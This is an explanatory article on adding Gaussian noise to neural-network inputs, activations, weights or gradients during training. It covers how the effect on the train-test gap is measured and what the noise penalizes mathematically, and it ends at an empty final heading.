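# Gaussian noise injected during neural-network training and its effect on the gap between training and test error

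## What are the train–test gap and Gaussian noise injection?

Gaussian noise injection means adding random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to a neural network's inputs, the values passed between its layers, its weights or its gradients during training. People use it mainly as a regularizer, a change to training meant to improve performance on new data, often with a worse fit to the training data. It is usually meant to reduce the train–test gap, the difference between a network's error on the examples it trained on and its error on examples from outside the training set.

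### Networks, losses and gaps

A layered network turns an input x, say the pixel values of an image, into an output through a chain of simple operations. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, write a network of L layers as

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_k = \phi(W_k h_{k-1}), \quad k = 1, \dots, L.$$

Here $W_k$ is a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The function φ acts on each entry separately; a common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $h_k$ are the activations of layer k. Most networks also add an adjustable constant, the bias, to each entry before φ, and w stands for all the adjustable numbers. In a classifier, the last layer usually omits φ and produces one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the prediction $f_w(x)$ is the class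 with the highest probability.

The training set S consists of n examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$. Theory treats them as independent draws from an unknown distribution D. A test set T holds further draws from D that play no part in training. The 0-1 loss on S is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong, which is the same thing as its error rate:

$$R_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f_w(x_i) \neq y_i],$$

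where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. $R_T(w)$ is the same average over the test set.

Training cannot minimize this quantity directly, because a tiny change in the weights almost never flips a prediction and the derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere. It minimizes a smooth surrogate loss instead. For classification that is usually the cross-entropy, built from the probability $p_w$ that the network assigns to the correct label:

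$$L_S(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_w(y_i \mid x_i).$$

If the predicted probability of the correct class rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the cross-entropy on that example drops from 0.51 to 0.11, while the 0-1 loss stays at zero. The train–test gap in cross-entropy can therefore differ from the gap in 0-1 loss.

Each training step picks a random batch B of examples, computes the gradient of the surrogate loss on that batch (the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight), and moves the weights a little way downhill:

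$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L_B(w),$$

with η, the learning rate, setting the length of the step.

What one would like to know is the error rate on the whole distribution, $R_D(w) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f_w(x) \neq y]$. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) splits this kind of quantity into the loss on the training set plus a remainder, and the remainder is the generalization gap:

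$$R_D(w) = R_S(w) + \underbrace{\big(R_D(w) - R_S(w)\big)}_{\text{generalization gap}}.$$

A network can have a small gap and still perform poorly. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on both training and test data, so its gap is about zero.

Nobody can compute $R_D$ without knowing D. The test set stands in for it, which gives the train–test gap,

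$$R_T(w) - R_S(w).$$

A network with a training error of 0.01 and a test error of 0.26 has a train–test gap of 0.25. With 10,000 test examples, the measured test error has a sampling error of about 0.004, provided nobody has used the test set to choose among networks.

### Where the noise goes in

In *Navigating Noise*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) distinguish artificial noise, which the experimenter adds, from the natural noise already in a data set, such as wrong labels. We consider only artificial noise. Below, ε, Z and ξ are lists of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which we call the noise level. The program draws fresh numbers at every step, and about two thirds of them fall between −σ and σ.

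Activation noise enters during the forward pass, the computation that runs from input to output. The additive version replaces the activations of a layer with

$$\tilde h_k = h_k + \varepsilon,$$

and the next layer works on $\tilde h_k$. The program then computes the gradient with ε held constant, updates the clean weights, and throws ε away. When several layers have noise, each new draw lands on activations that the noise further down has already shifted. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022), in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, treat the same operation as a separate random function, $g(x) = x + z$, that sits between two layers. Practice varies on one detail: Camuto and colleagues add the noise after φ, Ferianc and colleagues before it.

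The multiplicative version scales each activation by a random factor close to 1:

$$\tilde h_k = h_k \circ (1 + \varepsilon) = h_k + h_k \circ \varepsilon,$$

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The right-hand side shows it to be additive noise whose standard deviation is σ times the size of the activation, so an activation of zero receives none. This is the Gaussian relative of dropout, the widely used method that sets each activation to zero with some probability p. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, give the matching noise level, σ² = p/(1−p). Dropping half the activations corresponds to σ = 1, and dropping a fifth to σ = 0.5.

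Transient weight noise perturbs the weights only for as long as it takes to compute a gradient:

$$g = \nabla L_B(w + Z), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta g.$$

The program measures the slope at w + Z but applies the update to w, so Z itself is not carried into the new weights. *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues, 2026) gives a general algorithm that averages over several draws of Z per step; a single draw is the simplest case. Weight noise can also be multiplicative, with each weight W becoming W(1 + ε).

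Persistent weight noise goes into the update and stays there:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L_B(w) + \xi.$$

The next step starts from the perturbed weights, and the one after that from weights with two perturbations in them. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, found an exact bridge between this and the transient kind. Let the program subtract at each step the noise it added at the previous one:

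$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\nabla L(w_t) + \xi_{t+1} - \xi_t.$$

Now follow the weights with their latest noise removed, $z_t = w_t - \xi_t$. Substituting gives

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta \nabla L(z_t + \xi_t),$$

which is transient weight noise applied to z. All that separates the two placements, then, is whether anything ever takes the noise out again.

Input noise injection adds Gaussian noise ε to the input x before the first layer and leaves the rest of the training step unchanged. Gradient noise injection adds ε to the minibatch gradient $\nabla L_B(w)$ just before the weight update.

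### Why equal values of σ are not comparable

The symbol is the same in every placement, but the quantity is not.

| Placement | What σ = 0.1 does |
|---|---|
| Additive activation noise | shifts each activation by about 0.1, whatever its size |
| Multiplicative activation noise | shifts each activation by about 10% of its size |
| Transient weight noise | shifts each weight by about 0.1 during one gradient computation |
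| Persistent weight noise | shifts each weight by about 0.1 at every update, for good |
| Gradient noise | shifts each weight by about 0.1η at every update, for good |

The most obvious problem is that a value of σ means little without the typical size of whatever the noise perturbs, even when comparing two layers of one network. For example, multiplying all the weights and biases of one layer of a ReLU network by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. But the activations between the two layers become ten times larger, so additive activation noise with a fixed σ changes the next layer's output by only a tenth as much.

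Noise can also accumulate. If nothing pulled the weights back, t steps of persistent noise would leave them with a total displacement of σ√t, so σ = 0.001 over 10,000 steps amounts to 0.1. In *Effects of Noise on Convergence and Generalization in Recurrent Networks* (1994), Jim, Horne and Giles trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and reuse the same weights at each symbol, to recognize binary strings with an even number of ones and an even number of zeros. Noise that accumulated from symbol to symbol gave its best generalization at lower amplitudes, and over a narrower range, than noise that was removed after each symbol. Their steps are symbols within a string, not training updates, but the noise adds up in a similar way.

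The number of steps before noise has an effect also depends on where the noise is added. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, study networks that have already reached zero training loss, where plain gradient descent would stop. Noise inside the loss, such as transient weight noise or dropout, moves the weights on a time scale of 1/(ησ²) steps, while Gaussian noise on the gradient takes on the order of 1/(η²σ²). At η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, that is 1,000 steps against 10,000. These results are for the limit of small learning rates, so a real training run will not match the counts exactly. Because the two time scales differ by a factor of 1/η, no fixed conversion rate between the two values of σ can hold across learning rates.

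### Weight noise in a linear layer is output noise

One conversion is exact. Consider the linear part of a single layer, before φ, with the input as a row vector x and the output as xW. Add independent noise of level σ to every weight. The output becomes x(W + Z) = xW + xZ, and the noise on output j is

$$(xZ)_j = \sum_i x_i Z_{ij}.$$

Each term is Gaussian with variance $x_i^2\sigma^2$. Variances of independent terms add, so the sum is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i x_i^2 = \sigma^2\lVert x\rVert^2$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the Euclidean length of $x$. Different outputs use different columns of $Z$, so their noise is independent. For a given input, adding noise of level $\sigma$ to the weights therefore gives the same output distribution as adding noise of level $\sigma\lVert x\rVert$ directly to the outputs.

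If x = (2, 2, 1, 0) and σ = 0.1, the four weights leading to one output contribute variances of 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 and 0. These sum to 0.09, so the output noise has standard deviation 0.3, which is σ times the length of x, √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. If the bias is also noisy, it acts like a weight on a constant input of 1, so ‖x‖² becomes ‖x‖² + 1 and the output noise rises to about 0.32. Wide layers amplify the effect. An input with 1,000 entries of size 1 has length 31.6, so weight noise of only 0.01 produces noise of about 0.32 in every output.

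The identity is useful in practice because the obvious way to program transient weight noise, drawing one Z and running the whole batch through the same perturbed weights, correlates the noise across examples. For two inputs x and x′, the noise on a given output has covariance σ² x·x′, which averaging over the batch does not cancel. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) shows that the variance of the gradient falls in proportion to one over the batch size when each example gets an independent draw, but falls at first and then levels off when the batch shares one.

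Giving every example its own weight matrix would fix this but require too much computation. Kingma and colleagues calculate that a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units would need a million random numbers per example. The matrix product for the batch would also split into separate products that run poorly on parallel hardware. Sampling the output noise directly takes only 1,000 random numbers per example and keeps the single matrix product. The program computes xW for the batch as usual, then adds Gaussian noise of level σ‖x‖ to each row, where x is that row's input. Each example in effect gets its own draw of the weights, which lowered the test error at nearly every noise level in Leblanc and colleagues' experiments.

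The trick is exact only for fully connected layers that use each weight once per example. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of an image, so perturbing one weight affects the outputs at all positions and makes their noise correlated. Adding independent noise to the outputs would lose that correlation. For these layers, Flipout, the method of Wen and colleagues, draws one perturbation for the batch and flips its signs with a different random pattern for each example, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a shared draw.

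### Origins

Of these methods, input noise has been studied the longest in the neural-network literature. Ferianc and colleagues credit Sietsma and Dow (1991) with pioneering work on its benefits. In *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995), Bishop tied the practice to a penalty on the network's derivatives. Reed and Marks explain in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs* (1999) that with fresh noise at every presentation, the network never receives exactly the same input twice, so it cannot simply memorize the training data.

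In 1992, Murray and Edwards tested weight noise in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*. They trained small networks to tell patches of face images that show an eye from patches that do not. Accuracy on unseen images, averaged over 35 trained networks per noise level, rose from 67.9% without noise to 75.4% when the noise reached 40% of each weight's size. The noise was uniform, not Gaussian, and they reduced it as training converged. They also noted that weight noise differs from input noise because a disturbance to one input affects all the connections that leave it, whereas each weight has its own disturbance.

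Hinton and van Camp used Gaussian noise for a different purpose in their 1993 paper, *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They used it to limit how much information each weight could carry, and the noise level for each weight was learned during training. They tested the method on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, with 105 training cases for a network of 521 weights. Squared error, relative to the error from always guessing the average, was 0.286 for the noisy network and 0.967 for the same network with noise-free, unpenalized weights. The noisy network also had a penalty on the information in its weights, so the improvement can't be attributed to the noise alone. Ordinary weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, reached 0.317. The paper also contains an early form of the identity in the previous section, since Hinton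 and van Camp replaced the noisy weights into a hidden unit with the mean and variance of the unit's total input.

In *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, An (1996) compared several places to inject noise, using one regression problem and one classification problem. Input noise improved generalization on both, while weight noise helped only on the classification problem. Output noise and noise on the weight changes (now called persistent weight noise) had practically no effect. An's analysis explains the result for weak output noise, which adds only a constant to the function that training minimizes and so doesn't change its gradient.

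## How is the effect of noise on the gap measured?

The usual experiment is a noise sweep. The experimenter fixes the data set, the architecture, the learning rate and the number of training steps, then trains the same network at several values of σ, including σ = 0. Each value gets several runs with different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's initial weights, the order of its training examples and its noise draws. If run k at noise level σ ends with weights $w_{\sigma,k}$, the average gap over K seeds is

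$$G(\sigma) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_T(w_{\sigma,k}) - R_S(w_{\sigma,k})\big],$$

and the effect of the noise on the gap is G(σ) − G(0).

Useful noise levels can differ by orders of magnitude, so experimenters often space the levels they test by a constant factor. For transient weight noise, Leblanc and colleagues used seven levels, doubling from 0.00125 to 0.08, with five seeds at each, for a total of 35 training runs for one method on one data set.

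Holding everything else fixed can favor one end of the sweep, because a learning rate tuned without noise may suit σ = 0 better than σ = 0.1. Retuning at every noise level removes that advantage but takes far more compute. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the sampling of the data, the initial weights and the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) all shift results markedly. Their ideal comparison would vary all of these over many trials, which they say takes a prohibitive amount of compute. The noise can also have more than one setting. Ferianc and colleagues search over both σ and the probability of adding noise to a given batch, and σ = 0.1 in half the batches is a different treatment from σ = 0.1 in all of them.

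### Noise on or off at evaluation

After training, the experimenter can measure error with the noise switched off (clean evaluation) or left on (noisy evaluation). Ferianc and colleagues inject noise only during training, and contrast this with Bayesian neural networks, which keep it on afterwards. Clean evaluation measures the network that most people would use. Noisy evaluation suits studies of the random network itself, such as Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani's. Their theorems concern the average output of a network with noise between its layers.

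Evaluating the same weights with and without noise can give quite different results. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks with transient weight noise at σ = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, then plots each network's test accuracy across a range of evaluation noise levels, with zero noise corresponding to clean evaluation. The paper also proves that average test loss rises with evaluation noise when the noise is small and the test loss curves upward on average around the trained weights.

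A plot of accuracy against σ can come from adding noise to a network after training. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) takes one image classifier trained without injected noise and perturbs all its finished weights at 17 levels from 0.0001 to 1. The resulting curve measures how much disturbance the finished network tolerates. It is not evidence about the effect of noise during training, although a plot of that effect can have the same axes.

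If the noise is left on during evaluation, the result also depends on how many draws are averaged and what is averaged. *Escaping Parameter Space* computes the accuracy under each of ten draws and averages the ten accuracies. The other option is to average the network's outputs over many draws and make a single prediction from the average. Suppose the prediction for some image is right in 70% of draws. Averaging accuracies counts 0.3 of an error for that image, while averaging outputs usually counts none, because the correct class usually has the highest average score. For an image that is right in only 30% of draws, averaging accuracies counts 0.7 of an error, while averaging outputs probably counts 1. A good classifier has many more images of the first kind, so averaging outputs tends to give the lower error.

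A single noise draw can be enough to estimate test error. With activation noise, every test image gets its own random numbers, so much of the random variation averages out across images. If 400 of 10,000 images each have a 50% chance of being misclassified under the noise and the rest always get the same result, the measured error varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of √(400 × ¼)/10,000 = 0.001, and averaging ten draws cuts that to about 0.0003. With weight noise, one perturbation usually serves for the whole test set, which correlates the errors just as a shared draw does within a training batch, so more draws are worth the extra computation. In training, Leblanc and colleagues found that using more than one draw per step improved the final test loss very little.

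### When to measure the training error

Many training programs print a running training error, accumulated batch by batch over an epoch (one pass through the training set). This number is convenient but wrong for measuring the gap, because the weights change during the epoch and noise is being injected.

Suppose a network has a running training error, measured during training with noise on, of 3%. After training, its clean training error is 0.5% and its clean test error is 2%. The gap is 1.5 percentage points if calculated from the clean training error, but −1 point if calculated from the running one. This discrepancy grows with σ because stronger noise raises the running training error whether or not it changes the clean network. A sweep that compares running training error with clean test error will therefore show a shrinking gap even where noise has no effect on generalization. Evaluating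 the training and test sets in the same mode, with the final weights frozen, avoids this problem.

A network's final weights depend partly on when training stopped. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, deals with this by averaging each run's score over its last few checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) before comparing runs with different seeds.

### Choosing σ

An experimenter who publishes the full curve of the gap against noise level does not have to choose a level. Problems arise when the experimenter claims that one level is best.

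Picking the σ with the lowest test error makes noise look better than it is. If seven noise levels have the same true error, and each measured average is off by an independent random amount with standard deviation 0.002, the lowest of the seven will be about 0.0027 below the true error on average, an apparent gain due only to chance. Leblanc and colleagues mark each method's lowest mean test error across noise levels. That is reasonable for comparing methods with the same number of levels to choose from, but the marked values probably slightly underestimate error on new data.

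A validation set, kept apart from the training and test sets, avoids the problem if it is large enough. At an error rate of 2%, a validation set of 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.0044, which is too large to reliably rank noise levels whose true errors differ by a few thousandths.

It is better to minimize the validation error than the gap, because enough noise will close the gap by making the network no better than guessing.

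### Why a smaller gap is not the same as a better network

Write Δ for the change in a quantity when σ goes from zero to some chosen level. Since the gap is a difference, its change splits exactly:

$$\Delta(\text{gap}) = \Delta R_T - \Delta R_S.$$

The gap can shrink because test error fell or because training error rose, but the network is better at its task only if test error fell.

A hypothetical network has a training error of 0% and a test error of 2%. Adding noise during training raises the training error to 3% and the test error to 4%. This halves the gap, from 2 percentage points to 1, but doubles the error rate on new data. The change in the gap is the change in test error minus the change in training error, or 2 − 3 = −1 percentage point.

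*Noise Injection* (2025) compares classifiers trained on small data sets with and without noise. Its gap is the difference between a classifier's scores on data similar to the training data and on data from other sources. This is not a train–test gap, but it can also narrow because the better score falls. In one run, noise cut the gap in AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, from 0.233 to 0.077. AUROC on data from other sources rose from 0.661 to 0.713, but AUROC on similar data fell from 0.895 to 0.790, which accounts for two thirds of the narrowing. On another measure, noise narrowed the gap from 0.250 to 0.240 while both scores got worse.

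### The MNIST sweep of 2022

A small sweep by Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani puts most of these choices to work. It accompanies a theorem about generalization bounds, which is the main subject of their paper. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits in ten classes. The network has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 250 neurons and ten outputs. Every neuron applies a shifted sigmoid,

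$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} - \frac{1}{2},$$

so no activation can leave the range from −0.5 to 0.5. The noise is additive activation noise after each layer, and the sweep runs from σ = 0 to σ = 0.5. The upper levels are severe. At σ = 0.3, the standard deviation of the noise is 60% of the largest value that an activation can take.

They trained on 59,000 images and kept 1,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. They used a cross-entropy training loss, a learning rate of 0.3, and a momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each update over into the next.

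Their figure plots the training and test losses against σ and marks two gaps, 0.018 and 0.013. The caption attributes them to "σ = 0, 0.3", but neither the caption nor the text specifies which gap belongs to which noise level. If the two lists are in the same order, the gap falls from 0.018 without noise to 0.013 at σ = 0.3, a drop of a little over a quarter.

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani kept the noise on at evaluation and averaged 1,000 noisy outputs for each plotted point to approximate the expected output that their theorem describes. Averaging removes nearly all the randomness. The noise on the output layer, for example, shrinks from 0.3 to 0.3/√1,000, or about 0.01. They explain the small effect of noise on accuracy by noting that training by gradient descent is noisy anyway, which makes sense only if the injected noise was also on during training.

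It is less clear which loss they plotted. The figure's axis is labelled 0-1 loss, but according to the appendix, everything except training, including reported accuracy, uses the ramp loss with a margin of 0.1. The ramp loss depends on how far the correct class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes. It is 1 if the correct class is not ahead, 0 if it leads by at least 0.1, and somewhere between for a smaller lead, so it is never lower than the 0-1 loss. Fathollah Pour's master's thesis, *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes of Functions* (2022), has the same figure, axis label and sentence about the ramp loss. If the curves show the ramp loss, the marked gaps are not exactly differences in error rate.

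Neither the paper nor the thesis mentions more than one training run per noise level, and the entry for error bars in the paper's checklist is "N/A". The appendix describes error bars as negligible, but this refers to averaging many noisy outputs of one trained network, which does not measure how much results would vary between networks trained from different seeds.

The two gaps alone do not settle whether noise improved the network. A training loss can't be negative, so a gap of 0.018 means that the noise-free test loss was at least 0.018. Suppose that the training loss was zero there. Each of these invented results at σ = 0.3 would produce the second gap:

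| Training loss | Test loss | Gap | Effect on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.013 | fewer mistakes |
| 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.013 | no change |
| 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.013 | many more mistakes |

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani write that training and test accuracy remain almost unchanged even at σ = 0.2, which is evidence against a dramatic change in either direction, at least up to that level. They don't say the same of σ = 0.3, where they marked the smaller gap. They call the experiment preliminary and use it mostly as a sanity check that the noise their theorem needs does no harm. It supports that claim reasonably well, but it is much weaker evidence that noise narrows the gap, and they do not present it as such.

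### Is a difference of 0.005 more than chance?

For one trained network, the clean training error is exact, because the training set is the very thing it describes. All the sampling error in the gap comes from the test set. With m test images, its standard deviation (the standard error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{R_T(1-R_T)}{m}},$$

which for an error rate of 2% and 10,000 images is √(0.02 × 0.98/10,000) = 0.0014.

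A comparison involves two gaps, so if each network had its own test set, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.0014, or about 0.002. The observed difference of 0.005 is 2.5 times that, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 80.

Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so only those that exactly one network gets wrong affect the difference. If the noise-free network alone fails on 100 images and the noisy one alone fails on 50, the difference in test error is 50/10,000 = 0.005, with a standard error of about √150/10,000 = 0.0012. So the sampling of test images probably doesn't explain the whole difference, if the plotted quantity is the error rate.

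But this only shows that two particular sets of weights differ. Two networks trained at σ = 0 would differ too, and the sweep includes only one network per noise level, so we can't tell by how much.

Other work gives some idea of how large that variation could be. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) finds that runs of the same training recipe differ in test accuracy mainly because the test set is finite. Their performance on the whole distribution hardly varies. What varies is which of the borderline examples each run gets right. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a run gets test image i wrong. If mistakes on different images are independent from run to run, the variance of the test error between runs is

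$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i(1-q_i).$$

This variance is at most the square of the standard error above, with the average of the $q_i$ as the error rate, and is well below that limit when most images are easy for every run. On MNIST at 2% error, the standard deviation between runs would be 0.0014 or less.

In these measurements, sampling test items caused more variation in accuracy than differences between training runs. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), the variance of language classifiers from sampling test items was 3.6 times the variance between runs on SST-2, a test of sentiment in film reviews, where all 25 runs classified 82% of the items correctly. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it was 2.9 times. In *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise* (2026), image classifiers without injected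 noise reached an accuracy of 0.765 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.001 over three seeds. The sampling error for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is about 0.0019. Dropout scored 0.764, a difference no larger than the standard deviation between seeds.

But sometimes one run is better than another across the board, and then the mistakes are not independent. The same recipe that gave a standard deviation of 0.002 on MNLI gave 0.061 on RTE, a related task on which training is unstable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* finds a genuine difference between runs for the large version of the language model BERT. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the variation between training runs for a language model at roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-item test. No rule of thumb covers all these cases, so researchers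 have to measure the spread in each noise sweep.

The spread then determines how many seeds the sweep needs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of reinforcement-learning agents, uses a standard formula for paired runs. Adapted to this setting, let V be the variance, from seed to seed, of the difference in gap between a run with noise and a run without. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about

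$$K = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\, V}{\delta^2}$$

seeds at each noise level, rounded up, with a minimum of two. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.0014 at each level, and the runs are independent, V is 2 × 0.0014². Two seeds per level would then be enough to find a difference of 0.005, although the formula is optimistic for such small numbers. With a standard deviation of 0.005, it takes 16. A true difference of 0.001 takes 31 even in the quieter case.

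Repeated runs on the same 10,000 test digits show whether noise helps on those digits, but claims about new digits are still subject to the test set's sampling error, which more seeds do not reduce. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* therefore treats the two questions separately. It calls for 5 runs of each method to compare two methods on SST-2 itself. Including the sampling variance of the test items would raise that to 20, even though the items are the same in every run.

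## What does noise in the activations penalize?

Activation noise is random, but it changes the training loss by a definite amount on average. For the last layer of a network, a few lines of algebra give that amount exactly. Take a network with one output and the squared loss, half the square of the output minus the label. The last layer multiplies the activations h by a list of weights v, so its output is v·h. With noise ε on the activations, the error v·h − y becomes v·h − y + v·ε, and the loss is

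$$\tfrac12 (v\cdot h - y)^2 + (v\cdot h - y)(v\cdot\varepsilon) + \tfrac12 (v\cdot\varepsilon)^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero because ε has mean zero. In the last term, v·ε is a sum of independent Gaussian numbers with total variance σ²‖v‖². Writing $\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon$ for the average over the noise,

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\tfrac12 (v\cdot (h+\varepsilon) - y)^2\Big] = \tfrac12 (v\cdot h - y)^2 + \tfrac12\sigma^2\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

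This holds exactly for every σ. The added term is the penalty of ridge regression, which fits a linear model while keeping its weights small. With v = (3, 4) and σ = 0.1, the term is ½ × 0.01 × 25 = 0.125.

Multiplicative noise gives each activation its own standard deviation, σ|h_i|, so the penalty becomes ½σ² Σ v_i²h_i². Training can rescale neighboring layers, enlarging h and shrinking v without changing the output. This leaves the multiplicative penalty unchanged but can remove much of the additive one, unless something limits the rescaling, such as weight decay or a bounded activation function like the shifted sigmoid in the MNIST sweep.

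### Input noise and the slope of the network

When the noise passes through a nonlinear network f before it reaches the output, the average no longer has such a simple form. For weak noise, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\tfrac12 (f(x+\varepsilon) - y)^2\Big] \approx \tfrac12 (f(x)-y)^2 + \tfrac12\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\sigma^2 (f(x)-y)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

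The second term is the squared slope of the network's output with respect to its input. The third term has no lower limit, so the whole expression is unsuitable for direct minimization.

Bishop argued in 1995 that the third term can be ignored. With plenty of data and a flexible network, training with weak noise brings f(x) to within order σ² of the average label at x. The third term then has order σ⁴, which is negligible compared with the second. (Bishop's formula mistakenly has an extra factor of ½ on the third term, but this doesn't matter if the term is negligible.) The remaining second term is a form of Tikhonov regularization, which adds a penalty on a function's squared derivatives to the loss.

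The equivalence is looser than the title of Bishop's paper suggests, because a term that is small at the solution can still shift the solution. Suppose the labels follow a wave, sin(ωx), and unlimited training inputs are spread evenly along a line. The best prediction at a noisy input averages the wave over the places that input could have come from, so training on noisy inputs gives a wave of the same shape with its height multiplied by exp(−σ²ω²/2). Minimizing the squared loss plus the slope penalty multiplies the height by 1/(1 + σ²ω²) instead.

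| σω | Height after training with noise | Height after training with the slope penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

When the noise is weak, the penalty flattens the wave twice as much as the noise does, and the difference comes from the discarded third term. When the noise is strong, the penalty flattens the wave much less than the noise does. In both cases, fast waves shrink more than slow ones, so Bishop's result is a good guide to the kind of function that training with noise produces, but not to the exact solution.

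If each input occurs only once in a finite training set, the average label at x is the label of that example. Bishop's condition then requires the network to fit its training points, which is how Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) state it in *Staying on the Manifold*. They also point out that much of the penalty may be wasted, because real data tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input, and Gaussian noise is almost perpendicular to such a surface. For example, if images with 3,072 numbers lay on a ten-dimensional surface, about 0.3% of the noise's variance would be along it. The rest would flatten the network in directions that lead away from the data.

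Noise projected onto the surface penalizes only the slope along the surface. On simple geometric data such as spheres, rings and a rolled-up sheet, Jacobsen and colleagues found that networks trained with noise adapted to the surface generalized better than those trained with ordinary Gaussian noise when the surface was highly curved. On simpler surfaces, they did at least as well as networks trained without noise. These surfaces sit in three dimensions and have known shapes, but nobody knows the shape of the surface on which photographs lie.

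### Where the small-noise approximation fails

Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997) did not use the Taylor expansion in *Noise Injection: Theoretical Prospects*. Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise replaces its value at each input with a weighted average of the values around it. Heat spreads by the same formula, so if the loss at each input is the starting temperature there, the average loss under noise is the temperature at time σ²/2.

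The Taylor approximation estimates the loss near a training point from its derivatives at that point. This works if the loss varies smoothly over distances of about σ. It fails if there is a sharp feature within reach of the noise, even one that doesn't affect the derivatives at the training point. Its accuracy therefore depends on how smooth the network is away from the training data as well as at it.

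The Taylor expansion can fail even for a single ReLU. At an input of −0.1, the ReLU's output and all its derivatives are zero, so the expansion predicts that noise has no effect. With σ = 0.5, however, 42% of noise draws push the input above zero, and the average output is 0.15. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) accounts for this by replacing the ReLU with a blurred version. For multiplicative noise on the inputs, the expected training loss is approximately the loss of the same network with the blurred ReLU, plus further terms. The paper's formula for the blurred ReLU matches simulated averages up to a noise level of about 0.2.

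Strong noise also changes training in ways that a small penalty would not. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) shows that strong enough input noise suppresses the components of the gradient that align with the data, relative to the gradient's unstructured part.

Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron suggested that combining input noise with an explicit smoothness penalty might help. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) tried this with a penalty on the network's derivatives and reported smoother outputs with little extra computation.

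### An exact answer for random features

*On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) determines what the noise penalizes in one nonlinear model, without assuming that the noise is weak. The model is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights F are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights w. The noise is added to the training data and reaches the activations through F, rather than being injected there directly. Each example appears in several noisy copies, and the result holds as the number of copies goes to infinity and the network and data set grow large together.

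Training on the noisy copies is then equivalent to adding a weighted ridge penalty proportional to

$$w^\top R\, w, \qquad R = \hat\mu_1^2 F^\top F + \mu_3^2 I,$$

where I is the identity matrix and the two constants depend on the activation function and the noise level. The two parts correspond to two things that happen to the noise on its way through the first layer. Part of it passes through as if the layer were linear. This part is shared among the hidden neurons, and it adds a penalty on ‖Fw‖², the squared length of the weights that connect the inputs to the output in effect. The nonlinearity scrambles the rest into something that behaves like separate noise on each neuron, and this adds the ordinary ridge penalty ‖w‖², just as noise before a linear output layer does.

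The result relies on a conjecture that the random features can be replaced with Gaussian variables that have matching averages and correlations. In simulations, the predictions were accurate even for networks of moderate size. They also show a best noise level, above which more noise raises the test error again. Dhifallah and Lu call their noise parameter a variance, but it multiplies standard Gaussian noise, so it is a standard deviation, which matters when comparing values of σ.

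### Noise in every layer

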